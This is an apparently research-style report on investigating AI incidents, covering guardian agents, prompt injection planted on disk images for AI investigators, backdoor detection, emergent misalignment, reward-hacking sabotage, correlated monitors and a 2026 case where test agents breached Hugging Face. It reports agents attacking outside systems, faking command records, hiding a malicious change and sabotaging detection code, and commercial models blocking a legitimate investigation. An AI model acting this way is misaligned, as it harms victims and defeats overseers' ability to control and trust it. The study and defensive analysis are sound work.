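| Model | Attack success without a guardian | Relative reduction with a guardian | Implied success with a guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70b | 81.7% | 55.1% | about 37% |
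| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 26.7% | about 55% |
| Mistral | 58.7% | 62.8% | about 22% |
| Command-R | 48.6% | 29.9% | about 34% |

The guardians helped every model, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded with GPT-4.1. These are older models, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

To test whether guardians interfered with ordinary work, the researchers ran 500 episodes per environment with no adversary. An AI judge gave the agents' plans an average of 3.56 out of 5 without a guardian and 3.67 with one, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. This suggests that guardians did not lower the average quality of plans, but a low rate of false alarms would barely affect that average. If the guardian wrongly ended 2% of episodes and each of those scored 1, the average would fall by only about 0.05.

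At the financial firm, with 100 conversations a day, that 2% would mean the guardian wrongly stopped about two of them. If the assistant steered one client in 500, there would be one genuine case every five days. Even if the guardian caught every genuine case, about nine out of ten alarms would be false.

A guardian agent detects interference but doesn't identify the cause. Nöther and colleagues note that an agent might turn adversarial because of a prompt injection, a corrupted model file or a hallucination. The guardian ends the episode in every case. The experiment couldn't have tested whether the guardian can tell these causes apart, because the researchers created every adversary in the same way, by giving it instructions.

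### The price of intervening

Ending an episode can destroy the evidence of what caused it, since the text the model read may vanish when the process stops. The attacker may also notice the interruption and start deleting traces. Oygenblik and colleagues warn that attaching analysis tools to a running model may also crash it and destroy evidence of the attack.

But leaving the assistant running to learn more would expose clients to further losses. In most cases, the observer can avoid this choice by blocking the harmful action before it stops the process. It could hold the suspicious transaction, save the conversation and the state of the system, and pass the client to a human adviser. It could then continue the conversation on an isolated copy, with simulated tools that can't move real money, to see what the assistant would have done next. If saving the state would take too long to prevent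 serious harm, the observer should stop the assistant first and accept the loss of evidence.

Holding a single transaction also reduces the harm from a false alarm. A client who waits ten minutes for a person to approve a payment loses much less than one whose adviser disappears mid-conversation. The firm can reserve a complete shutdown for cases where several signs indicate harm or a person has confirmed the problem.

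An observer with the right to stop the assistant and replace its parts is worth attacking, because whoever controlled it could shut down the service, or install a poisoned model and label it known-good. An attacker might not need to break in, because an AI investigator reads material that the attacker may have written. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) reports experiments in which plain text planted on a disk image made AI investigators relabel photographs they couldn't see, report a false integrity error and send a request that could have warned the suspect. In the last case, the model identified the note as planted but followed it anyway. These were demonstrations with models running on local machines, so they don't show how often stronger systems would fail.

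The obvious precaution is to separate diagnosis from control. The observer can diagnose the cause using copies, without access to the live system or the internet, while a much simpler mechanism holds transactions and people approve any replacement of a component. This limits the damage a deceived observer can do, but the same paper points out that these restrictions don't protect the observer's conclusion. The firm would still want to check the diagnosis against evidence the attacker couldn't have written, such as the rates from repeated runs.

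Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Replaying real conversations on a copy makes the test harder to recognise than asking invented questions does, provided that the simulated tools return realistic answers. The unchanged control also gives some warning of a problem. If the assistant steered 30% of clients in service but hardly any in the control, the observer should not clear the weights. It wouldn't know whether the model had noticed the test or the copy was incomplete, but either would make the replay unreliable evidence of what happened.

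## Telling a planted behaviour from one learned by accident

Suppose the observer has replayed the financial firm's conversations with a clean retrieval store and the approved system prompt, and the assistant still steers clients toward the fraudulent product. The weights match the supplier's stored copy, and there is no sign of an intruder in the logs. The behaviour was therefore already in the weights when the supplier made the copy. Either somebody planted it during training or the model learned it from ordinary data.

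Most research on this question concerns backdoors in image classifiers, models that sort pictures into classes. These classifiers are far simpler than a financial assistant, but they suit experiments because researchers can plant a backdoor in some, leave others alone, and count how often a detector gets the answer right.

### The hummingbird and the junco

In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe an image classifier they downloaded from the internet, which nobody had tampered with. They found a patch of 25 by 25 pixels that made the model label 78% of hummingbird images as juncos when placed in the top left corner. Up close, the patch contains something like the eyes and beak of a junco.

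A natural backdoor is one that nobody planted. For example, a model that has to separate two kinds of small bird learns to rely on small details, so adding the right details to a photograph can change its answer. Some weakness of this sort is unavoidable. If a junco covered 80% of a hummingbird photograph, almost any classifier would label it a junco.

Scanners, the programs that look for planted backdoors, can mistake natural backdoors for planted ones. A typical scanner takes two classes and adjusts the pixels of a patch until the patch makes the model classify most images of one class as the other. If a small patch is enough, the scanner reports a planted backdoor, on the assumption that attackers prefer triggers that people won't notice. But the natural junco patch is also small, and some planted triggers are large, such as a colour filter over the whole picture. Allowing larger patches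 catches more planted triggers but also causes more false alarms. Liu and colleagues ran a scanner called ABS on 552 clean models, and when they allowed patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it wrongly flagged more than 400 of them.

Those models came from a round of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Liu and colleagues report that up to 40% of the clean models in that round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

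### Comparing the trigger with the classes

EX-RAY takes a trigger that a scanner has already found and checks whether it consists of the same features the model uses to tell the two classes apart. If it does, the trigger is probably natural.

The researchers first find the features that separate the classes. A classifier computes many intermediate values as it processes an image, and each value responds to some feature of the picture. The researchers replace some of a hummingbird image's values with those from a junco image and check whether the model now answers "junco". They also do the reverse, and look for the smallest set of features for which both swaps work. They start by swapping every feature, which always works, and then drop the features they don't need. Each feature gets a score between 0 (not needed) and 1 (needs complete replacement).

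Both swaps are necessary because a patch can fool the model either by adding signs of a junco or by hiding signs of a hummingbird, and a one-way search would miss the hidden signs. In one clean model, the one-way search produced two sets that shared only one feature, although the trigger was natural. The two-way search produced sets that largely agreed.

The researchers then run the same search on hummingbird images with and without the trigger, which gives the features that the trigger uses. An invented example shows how they compare the two sets. (Real internal features rarely have such tidy names.)

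| Internal feature | Separates hummingbirds from juncos | Used by a junco-like patch | Used by a purple square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Eye | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Plumage | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Purple colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Straight edges | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The overlap is the sum of the smaller of each feature's two scores. For the junco-like patch it is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, which is 90% of the smaller total, 2.0. For the purple square it is 0.2, or 9% of 2.2. EX-RAY labels a trigger natural if this percentage exceeds a chosen threshold, so it would label the patch natural and the square planted.

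The search is partly random and uses few images, so the two sets of features for a natural trigger sometimes don't overlap. EX-RAY therefore runs a second check, using each set in place of the other. It labels the trigger natural if the features that separate the birds can also switch the trigger's effect on and off, and the trigger's features can also make the model classify one bird as the other. Each swap has to work on more than 80% of the images.

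The results for one type of trigger, a coloured polygon, are typical:

| | ABS alone | ABS with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models accused, out of 276 | 254 | 198 |
| Clean models accused, out of 552 | 218 | 19 |
| Share of accusations that were correct | 54% | 91% |

Across all the sets of models tested, EX-RAY removed 78 to 100% of the false positives. It also mislabelled up to 30% of the planted triggers that the scanner had found, which increased the number of missed backdoors.

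In the table, where the scanner had found a trigger, EX-RAY judged it to be planted in 78% of the backdoored models and 9% of the clean ones. A "planted" verdict was therefore about nine times as likely for a backdoored model as for a clean one, a likelihood ratio that makes it useful evidence. But the verdict would be less reliable where planted backdoors are rarer than in this test, in which a third of the models had them. If only 5% of the triggers that scanners find in ordinary use were planted, a "planted" verdict would be right about one time in three.

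EX-RAY also classifies a trigger by what it is made of, not by who put it there, so if an attacker trained a model to respond to junco-like patches, it would probably label the trigger "natural". The method needs access to the model's internal values and a few clean images of every class.

### Backdoors in models that nobody attacked

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) took 20 known ways of planting a backdoor and looked for a natural counterpart of each in 56 normally trained models from the internet. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of them.

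Some triggers learned by accident were very strong. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused 93.8% of 50,000 test images to be assigned to the same wrong class. A planted trigger used for comparison covered 4.6% of the picture. In a model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, adding the single word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

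Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to the model's architecture and the training procedure. Liu and colleagues distinguish two cases, which would help with repairs. A natural backdoor between the classes for two similar birds reflects a real similarity and is hard to remove. One between two classes that look nothing alike suggests that some feature appeared too often in the data, which the developer can correct.

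An attacker may find and use a natural backdoor without touching the model. A film studio's rival, for example, could add "tomatoes" to good reviews. The doctored reviews would be a breach, much as in a prompt injection, even though the weakness came from a training fault. So when the observer decides that a weakness in the weights is natural, it still has to find out how the trigger got into the inputs.

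How a behaviour responds to repair might offer another clue to its origin. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) tested a training method meant to prevent both planted and natural backdoors. The method cut the success rate of planted triggers by a factor of about 55 on average, but that of natural triggers by a factor of only 1.75. If a suspicious behaviour nearly disappears under such training, that is weak evidence that it was planted. The evidence is inconsistent, though, because Tao and colleagues report that a different kind of retraining removed the natural backdoors they studied with less than a 2% loss of accuracy.

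### What detectors achieve now

These studies are several years old and cover small models. TrojAI continued long after them and extended to language models, and Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, give the results of the whole programme. (A trojan is another name for a backdoor.)

Two approaches to detecting backdoors emerged. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when there are similar models to compare against, but in large models the traces of a backdoor are too faint. The other, trigger inversion, works backward to find an input that sets off the behaviour, as ABS does. It takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew.

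Combining detectors also helped. In one round with image classifiers, a combination of all the eligible detectors did about as well as a judge who always gave the right answer a probability of 86%. The best combination of a single team's detectors scored the equivalent of 79%. An observer that relies on one detector therefore loses some accuracy.

Reese and colleagues also counted the clean models that at least half of the teams wrongly flagged. These made up 4 to 14% of the clean models in most rounds, and 126 of 1,730 (about 7%) over the first twelve rounds. EX-RAY's 40% is much higher, but it covers hard cases for scanning in general, while the 7% counts only mistakes shared by many teams' best detectors. In the later count for the same round, 2 of 72 clean models were wrongly flagged by half the teams.

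Some of these models may not have had natural backdoors. In several rounds, they tended to have had more adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately misleading inputs to make it harder to fool. In another round, half of them had been trained on the same dataset, one of eleven. The data might have caused real weaknesses, or the detectors might have worked badly on models trained with it. Nobody has yet determined which explanation is right, so even when most detectors agree on a false alarm, the cause may be a flaw in the detectors rather than a weakness in the model.

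To test for natural backdoors directly, the researchers tried to make triggers for the round 11 traffic sign classifiers by optimising patches of different sizes and positions against both clean and backdoored models. The patches worked about equally well on both kinds of model, except that some small patches on backdoored models succeeded more than 80% of the time. Many of these reproduced the planted trigger. No other small patch did so well, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time.

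The researchers concluded that planted triggers were effectively a different class of attack, but they also warned in the report's summary that natural trojans blur the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. Both statements can be true because the competition's organisers designed their triggers to be reliable, whereas a careful attacker might accept a trigger that works 60% of the time if it then passes for an accident. The natural patch in the earlier study worked on 93.8% of images, so 80% isn't a safe dividing line for other models. High reliability is some evidence that a trigger was planted, but low reliability does little to rule that out.

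Natural weaknesses can also be much broader than a patch. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that sorts satellite photographs and has learned to associate soccer fields with schools. An army could hide a base from it by building a soccer field there. Using over a million real satellite images, they tested whether a model's errors depended on things that should be irrelevant, such as the hour or the cloud cover. For military facilities, the error rate was very different in pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. They call this analysis exploratory, and the result overstates the effect because they tried many time windows and reported the most extreme. An observer could still use the same approach to look for weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

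The findings on language models are more discouraging. Reese and colleagues write that traditional detection methods are obsolete because there are so many possible text inputs and because triggers can be as subtle as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Their chapter on natural trojans in language models reports experiments only on planted ones. In one, a version of Llama 2 refused to help rob a bank, but agreed cheerfully when the name of a houseplant, written as one word, followed the request. The researchers measured which words the model drew on most while answering, and the trigger stood out. This measurement would help an observer that already had the harmful conversation, but it doesn't separate planted triggers from natural ones, since a natural trigger would presumably stand out too.

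Another experiment included a control that other studies could copy. The researchers used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features, and looked for any tied to a planted trigger, the word "playfully". Some layers of the backdoored model behaved differently from those of a clean model. But the differences also appeared with a harmless word, "talkative", and with ordinary text, so they weren't traces of the backdoor. An observer that hadn't tested the harmless word might have mistaken them for evidence of one.

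### Models that someone trained to do harm

A planted behaviour doesn't need an unusual trigger. Schneider and Breitinger's hypothetical drone is one that somebody has made "malicious by design", so that it drops its parcel when its camera sees a particular person. (If the culprit owns the drone and trained it himself, this is a deliberate design choice, not a breach, though the attack is no less criminal.)

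To see whether an investigator could notice, Schneider and Breitinger trained image classifiers on everyday pictures. One class stood in for the helipad, where the drone should drop its parcel, and another for the victim. They trained 30 networks normally, 30 in which the attacker had replaced the helipad pictures with pictures of the victim, and 30 in which he had added the victim and kept the helipad:

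| Training | Errors over all classes | Errors on helipad pictures | Victim-like pictures that trigger a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 44% | 40% | 1% |
| Victim replaces helipad | 44% | 99% | 60% |
| Victim added to helipad | 44% | 42% | 57% |

The overall error rate does not reveal a planted behaviour. Testing the drone on helipad pictures alone exposes a careless attacker, whose changes stopped it recognising helipads, but not one who kept the original behaviour. To catch the second attacker, the investigator has to test the drone on pictures like those of the victim.

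An investigator who doesn't know the target can still narrow the search. The researchers showed the third kind of network unlabelled groups of pictures and ranked its 97 possible answers by how often it gave each. Dropping the parcel typically ranked 4th for victim-like pictures and 12th for unrelated ones. Inside the network, pictures resembling the helipad shared some of their active features with the public helipad pictures, while victim-like pictures shared almost none. A group that often triggers the drop but shares few features with the helipad pictures is therefore worth investigating.

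The same approach might work at the financial firm. The observer could ask the assistant about many products and note any that it recommends for reasons unlike those in the supplier's published examples. But Schneider and Breitinger set engineering errors aside, so they compared tampered networks with sound ones. A drone that had learned by accident to mistake people for helipads might look much the same as a tampered one in these tests. The classifiers were also wrong 44% of the time, so they could often behave oddly without anyone having intended it.

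### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

If inspecting the model doesn't show whether the behaviour was planted, the observer can look for the training examples that taught it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that starts from a single harmful output. It groups the training examples by their effect on the weights, then makes the model approximately forget one group. If the harmful output remains as likely as before, that group wasn't responsible, and the investigator discards it. The investigator repeats this with the remaining examples until only the responsible ones are left.

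This amounts to a but-for test on the training data. In experiments with image classifiers and malware detectors under six types of poisoning attack, more than 98% of the examples the method identified were poisoned, and it found more than 96% of the poisoned examples.

However, each of those experiments contained an attack. If nobody had poisoned the data, a search like this could still return the ordinary examples that contributed most to the fault. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how well the method distinguishes poisoning from an accident. Telling the two apart depends on what the observer finds when it reads the examples.

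At the financial firm, 200 near-identical passages praising one obscure product, all from websites registered in the same week, would strongly suggest that someone had planted them. Thousands of passages from unrelated authors praising risky products in general would point to a training fault. Cases in between are harder to judge. For example, a few dozen enthusiastic reviews might come from the fraudster or from customers he had already fooled. As with the false web page earlier, the observer would need to learn who wrote them.

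Tracing a behaviour to its training data is harder with language models, because developers can't retrain one every time they want to test a suspect passage. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) instead uses influence functions to estimate how much a particular output would change if a passage had appeared in training slightly more often. The paper applies the method to models with up to 52 billion weights.

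In one of their examples, a model asked in conversation not to be shut down. One passage that had strongly influenced the answer was science fiction about a machine that wants to survive, though an investigator might well have suspected tampering. The researchers also found that influence was usually spread over many passages.

A training fault would probably produce such a spread, while a planted behaviour should more often trace back to a small, suspicious set of examples. This is a reasonable guess rather than an established test. The estimates are approximate, and a patient attacker could spread examples over many sites and vary the wording. In the running case, only the supplier has the training data needed for tracing, and it has an interest in finding poison rather than its own mistake.

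### Hostile behaviour without an attacker

Two studies from 2025 show why a model threatening people or sabotaging its work is poor evidence that a hostile person is behind it.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the security holes. The examples contained nothing about politics, violence or AI. Yet in unrelated conversations the resulting model sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, or gave users dangerous advice. On a set of selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did.

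The researchers meant to teach the model to write insecure code, but nobody had trained it to talk about enslaving people. In another version of the training data, the assistant wrote the same code, but the user asked for insecure code to teach a security class, and the model did not become broadly hostile. A likely explanation is that the original examples taught the model to behave like someone who deceives users, and that this carried over into other subjects. An investigator who searched the training data for hostile statements would have found none.

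*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar result for reward hacking, which means getting a good score in training without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. The researchers gave a model documents that described such tricks, then trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave more in ways it hadn't been trained to. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials.

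This sabotage came from a flaw in the training tasks, though a security team that found it would probably first suspect an intruder covering his tracks. The researchers supplied the documents about cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training. Telling the model during training that the tricks were acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, much as the security class did for Betley and colleagues.

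Hostility is good evidence of an attacker only if it is much more common in planted behaviour than in training faults, and there is little reason to expect that. The fraudster who wants the financial assistant to recommend his product also wants it to stay polite and accurate about everything else, because a rude assistant would soon attract attention. Broad hostility is more likely to come from an attacker who wants to cause damage than from one who wants money. Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 looked as hostile as anything in these experiments, and xAI traced it to its own code update.

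The hostility doesn't rule out an attacker either. Somebody who secretly added insecure code to the training data might cause the same broad misbehaviour as a side effect. The GPT-4o experiment would have looked the same from outside whether a saboteur had planted the 6,000 examples or a careless developer had collected them. The observer should still call the saboteur's case a breach, even though he never intended the hostility.

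The conditions that trigger a behaviour may reveal more about its origin than how hostile it looks. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain marker was present, and the model was then hostile mostly when the marker was present. If a meaningless string of characters reliably turns an assistant against its users, it is hard to see how ordinary data could have taught it that. Some caution is still sensible, because few people would have guessed that the word "tomatoes" could reverse the verdict on a film.

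### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

The methods described so far look for differences between planted and natural behaviour, but some backdoors may leave no usable difference. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Its result for inspectors who can read all the weights covers only certain simple networks. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved that, for some deeper networks, an inspector with access to the weights and unlimited computing power would do only slightly better than guessing.

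The 2026 proof covers a restricted class of networks that excludes ordinary language models. In that class, the total variation distance between models with a planted behaviour and honestly trained ones is close to zero, so no observer can tell them apart much better than by guessing. For other models, the proofs show that a clean inspection can't guarantee in general that nothing was planted, but they don't show that a typical attacker could escape detection. The dishonest trainers in these proofs run the training themselves, which gives them much more control than somebody who poisons a few web pages.

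The proofs also concern a search for a hidden backdoor before anyone has used it. Once the observer has the harmful conversations, it may be able to show that a particular phrase triggers the steering, even if it could never have found the phrase by examining the weights. It would still have to find out whether somebody planted the response.

Records of how the supplier ran the training are a separate source of evidence, which the proofs don't rule out. They can show where the data came from, who changed it and whether the supplier followed the approved procedure, which the finished weights may not reveal. But the records have to be thorough, because, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, a dishonest trainer could use the agreed data and program and tamper only with the random numbers that training starts from. A verifier would therefore have to supply those numbers or obtain proof that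 the trainer drew them honestly. Ordinary training logs weren't designed to provide such proof, so a supplier that wants to be able to clear itself later has to arrange for it before training begins.

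## What makes an observer independent

An observer that answers to neither the developer nor the operator avoids the supplier's conflict of interest, but it may still depend on them in other ways.

Independence of interest means nobody with a stake in the finding pays the observer, appoints it or can dismiss it. Independence of failure means no single attack or training flaw can affect both the observer and the system it watches. Independence of information means the observer collects its own records instead of getting them from the party being examined.

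Suppose a regulator appoints and pays a university laboratory to watch the financial assistant. Neither the firm nor the supplier can dismiss the laboratory, so it has independence of interest. But its observer runs on the supplier's language model, as the assistant does, and reads logs that the firm exports every night. If someone poisoned that model to favour the fraudulent product, the observer may also rate the product as sound. If an employee deletes the record of his own edit before the export, the observer will receive a log with nothing suspicious in it. An honest laboratory could therefore clear the guilty party in either case.

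Other arrangements would give the firm a different one of the three:

| Observer | Interest | Failure | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The university laboratory | Yes | No | No |
| A consultancy the firm hires, using an unrelated model and the firm's exported logs | No | Yes | No |
| A consultancy the firm hires, using the supplier's model and its own recorder on the firm's servers | No | No | Yes |

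Disclosure helps with a conflict of interest, because a reader who knows who paid can discount the finding. It helps less with the other two problems. For example, a reader who knows that the observer and the assistant share a model still can't tell which findings are wrong.

### When two observers make the same mistake

Suppose the firm uses two observers, and each misses 10% of breaches. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If their errors are correlated, the formula is

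chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of breaches that each one misses and ρ is the correlation. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are independent, and 1 means that the observers miss exactly the same breaches. At 0.5, the chance is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. (If the observers have different miss rates, p and q, the chance is pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).)

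Adding more observers may hardly help if their errors are correlated. Suppose each observer misses 10% of breaches and the correlation between their misses is 0.5. This could happen if, in half of the cases, the observers all catch the breach or all miss it, perhaps because of a common flaw, and in the other half they err independently. Three observers would then all miss the same breach 5.05% of the time, and adding more could not bring that below 5%. Three fully independent observers would all miss the same breach only 0.1% of the time.

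Correlation between observers also makes their agreement less convincing. Suppose each observer reports 90% of breaches and wrongly reports a breach in 2% of training faults. One observer's report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.02 = 45, which raises a prior breach probability of 5% to 70%. Matching reports from two independent observers would have a ratio of 2,025 and raise the probability to 99%. If the observers' reports have a correlation of 0.5, both for breaches and for training faults, the ratio is only about 84 and the probability about 82%.

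Detectors from separate teams can make the same mistakes. About 7% of the clean TrojAI models were wrongly flagged by at least half the teams. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 15% of clean models and their errors were independent, only about 1% of clean models would be wrongly flagged by at least half the detectors.

The firm can measure the correlation by staging breaches on a copy of its system. If each observer missed 20 of 200 breaches and both missed the same 11, the correlation would be 0.5. Because 11 is a small number, the true rate of joint misses could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%, but even 3% is clearly more than the 1% expected if the misses were independent. A real attacker may do better than the tests suggest, because he can look for an attack that both observers miss.

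Using different models as observers may not make their errors less correlated if those errors come from shared evidence. Two observers with nothing else in common will both miss a breach that left no trace in the log they share. The firm then needs another kind of record rather than a third observer.

### An observer inside the watched model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an observer that gets better information about the assistant by giving up most of its independence from the assistant's failures. The paper adds an observer role to Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight language model, beside the usual roles of user and assistant. The observer shares the assistant's weights, so it can draw on the internal computation behind an answer as well as on the text. The assistant never sees the observer's questions or answers, so they don't influence what it does next.

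The researchers first trained the observer to predict what the assistant would do, and to explain traits they had secretly put in the assistant's system prompt, such as talking like a pirate. They then trained it to reason about harder questions, including how the assistant's behaviour would change if someone edited the input. They checked its predictions against what the assistant did. Throughout, they trained the assistant to stay close to its original behaviour.

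They tested the observer on tasks such as detecting flattery, lies and cheating on code. The scores below are AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen bad example a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer inside the model | 0.907 |
| Training the assistant to be honest, then asking it | 0.864 |
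| A more capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| A decoder that translates the model's internal values into words | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant directly | 0.776 |

To test whether the shared weights mattered, the researchers gave two larger outside models the same training, and these scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This is some evidence that inside access helps, but it may exaggerate the benefit. The outside model in the table scored 0.828 without this training, so the training may have suited outside models badly. When allowed to reason before answering, the observer scored 0.823 and an outside monitor scored 0.822. The test for cheating on code also had only 40 examples.

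At the financial firm, an observer like this could predict whether the assistant would have recommended the product without the suspicious document. The prediction might help in choosing which replays to run, although a replay would be better evidence than a prediction.

An attacker who replaces the shared weights also replaces the observer. A hidden instruction in an email reaches both the assistant and the observer, because they read the same conversation. The researchers didn't test compromised weights or models with deliberately hidden goals. They did find that training the observer changed the assistant, since asking the assistant directly scored 0.892 afterwards, up from 0.776. They think bad tendencies could plausibly spread the other way, from the assistant to the observer.

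An attack that silences an observer does more harm to its reassurances than to its accusations. Take an observer that catches 90% of breaches and raises a false alarm in 2% of training faults. If a third of attacks silence it, it catches only 60%. The likelihood ratio of an accusation falls from 45 to 30, which is still useful. But silence used to be nearly ten times as likely under a training fault as under a breach, and now it is only about two and a half times as likely. The firm could therefore follow up an accusation from such an observer, but it shouldn't treat silence as clearance. (An attacker who can make the observer accuse innocent people would spoil the accusations as well.)

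### How Hugging Face and OpenAI found the source

Hugging Face began investigating its July 2026 breach without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its own AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion, and the company cut off the attackers' access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a system of autonomous AI agents had driven the entire attack. The company didn't know which model the agents ran on, or whether it was a commercial model that someone had tricked into helping or an open model without restrictions. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

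The company had used its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The company said the work took hours instead of days.

The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, which at first seemed unconnected to the breach. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, investigators made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials in files from an account that OpenAI's agents had used on an outside storage service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced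 two of those credentials after the breach. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its own investigation.

The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because some had been exposed on the public internet and two unrelated intruders might have found the same ones. Coincidence is a much less likely explanation for the matching server name and storage account. The match was also convincing because each company had collected its evidence separately and did not have to rely on the other's account.

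OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack during ExploitGym, an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public with more safeguards, played a smaller part. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

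Hugging Face correctly diagnosed a breach of its own systems, but it couldn't tell from its logs that the agents belonged to a company that was testing them, because most of that evidence was at OpenAI.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. The investigators had a copy of the message board that the agents had set up without permission, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and private reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

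Their finding on motive differed from the earlier ones. In July, OpenAI said that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions. Hugging Face reached the same view in a later timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces at length. It was sensible to infer this from the agents' actions, because the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test.

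But the transcripts showed the agents already had a way to work out the answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI wasn't running such a check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the answers.

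The difference between the two motives matters for preventing a repeat. Protecting the answers better wouldn't have removed this motive, but removing the impossible tasks might have. The agents' reasoning is fairly good evidence of their motive, because they tried hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning. Hugging Face, which mainly had a record of their actions, couldn't easily have told the two motives apart.

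The investigators were only partly independent. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although they stated that the report disclosed any removals important to their conclusions. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stood by their findings. These disclosures make it easier for readers to take the conflict of interest into account.

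The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their records. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, which might have left out important agents. When the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To check these, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a good test of whether the transcripts matched the board messages, but OpenAI had supplied both.

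Some doubts remained. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had faked the record of a command or its output. The investigators found only crude tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler fakes. OpenAI had copied the message board after agents gained administrator rights over the system that held it, so an agent might have changed the messages before they were copied. The investigators couldn't question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and they didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report.

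The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made ordinary errors, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first Sol agent to summarise this didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. Another Sol agent, asked to review the episode, said the first might have overstated the concern. The second opinion was worse than the first, which is a risk when both come from the same model. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies by Sol, but weren't confident they would have caught any.

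None of this casts much doubt on who attacked Hugging Face, because the two companies' matching evidence didn't depend on Sol's reading. The finding on motive is less certain, although people read and quoted some of the key reasoning themselves.

The cause of the agents' behaviour is harder to settle. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During some of that training, agents had an unintended message board and internet access, which might have rewarded the wrong habits. OpenAI also set up the test with impossible tasks and reduced safeguards. The most likely verdict is therefore a training fault combined with an operational fault. But the outside investigators weren't asked to examine how the behaviour arose in training, so the finding of a training fault rests on OpenAI's account. METR has called for independent investigations of such root causes,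 which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### Levels of assurance and continuous checks

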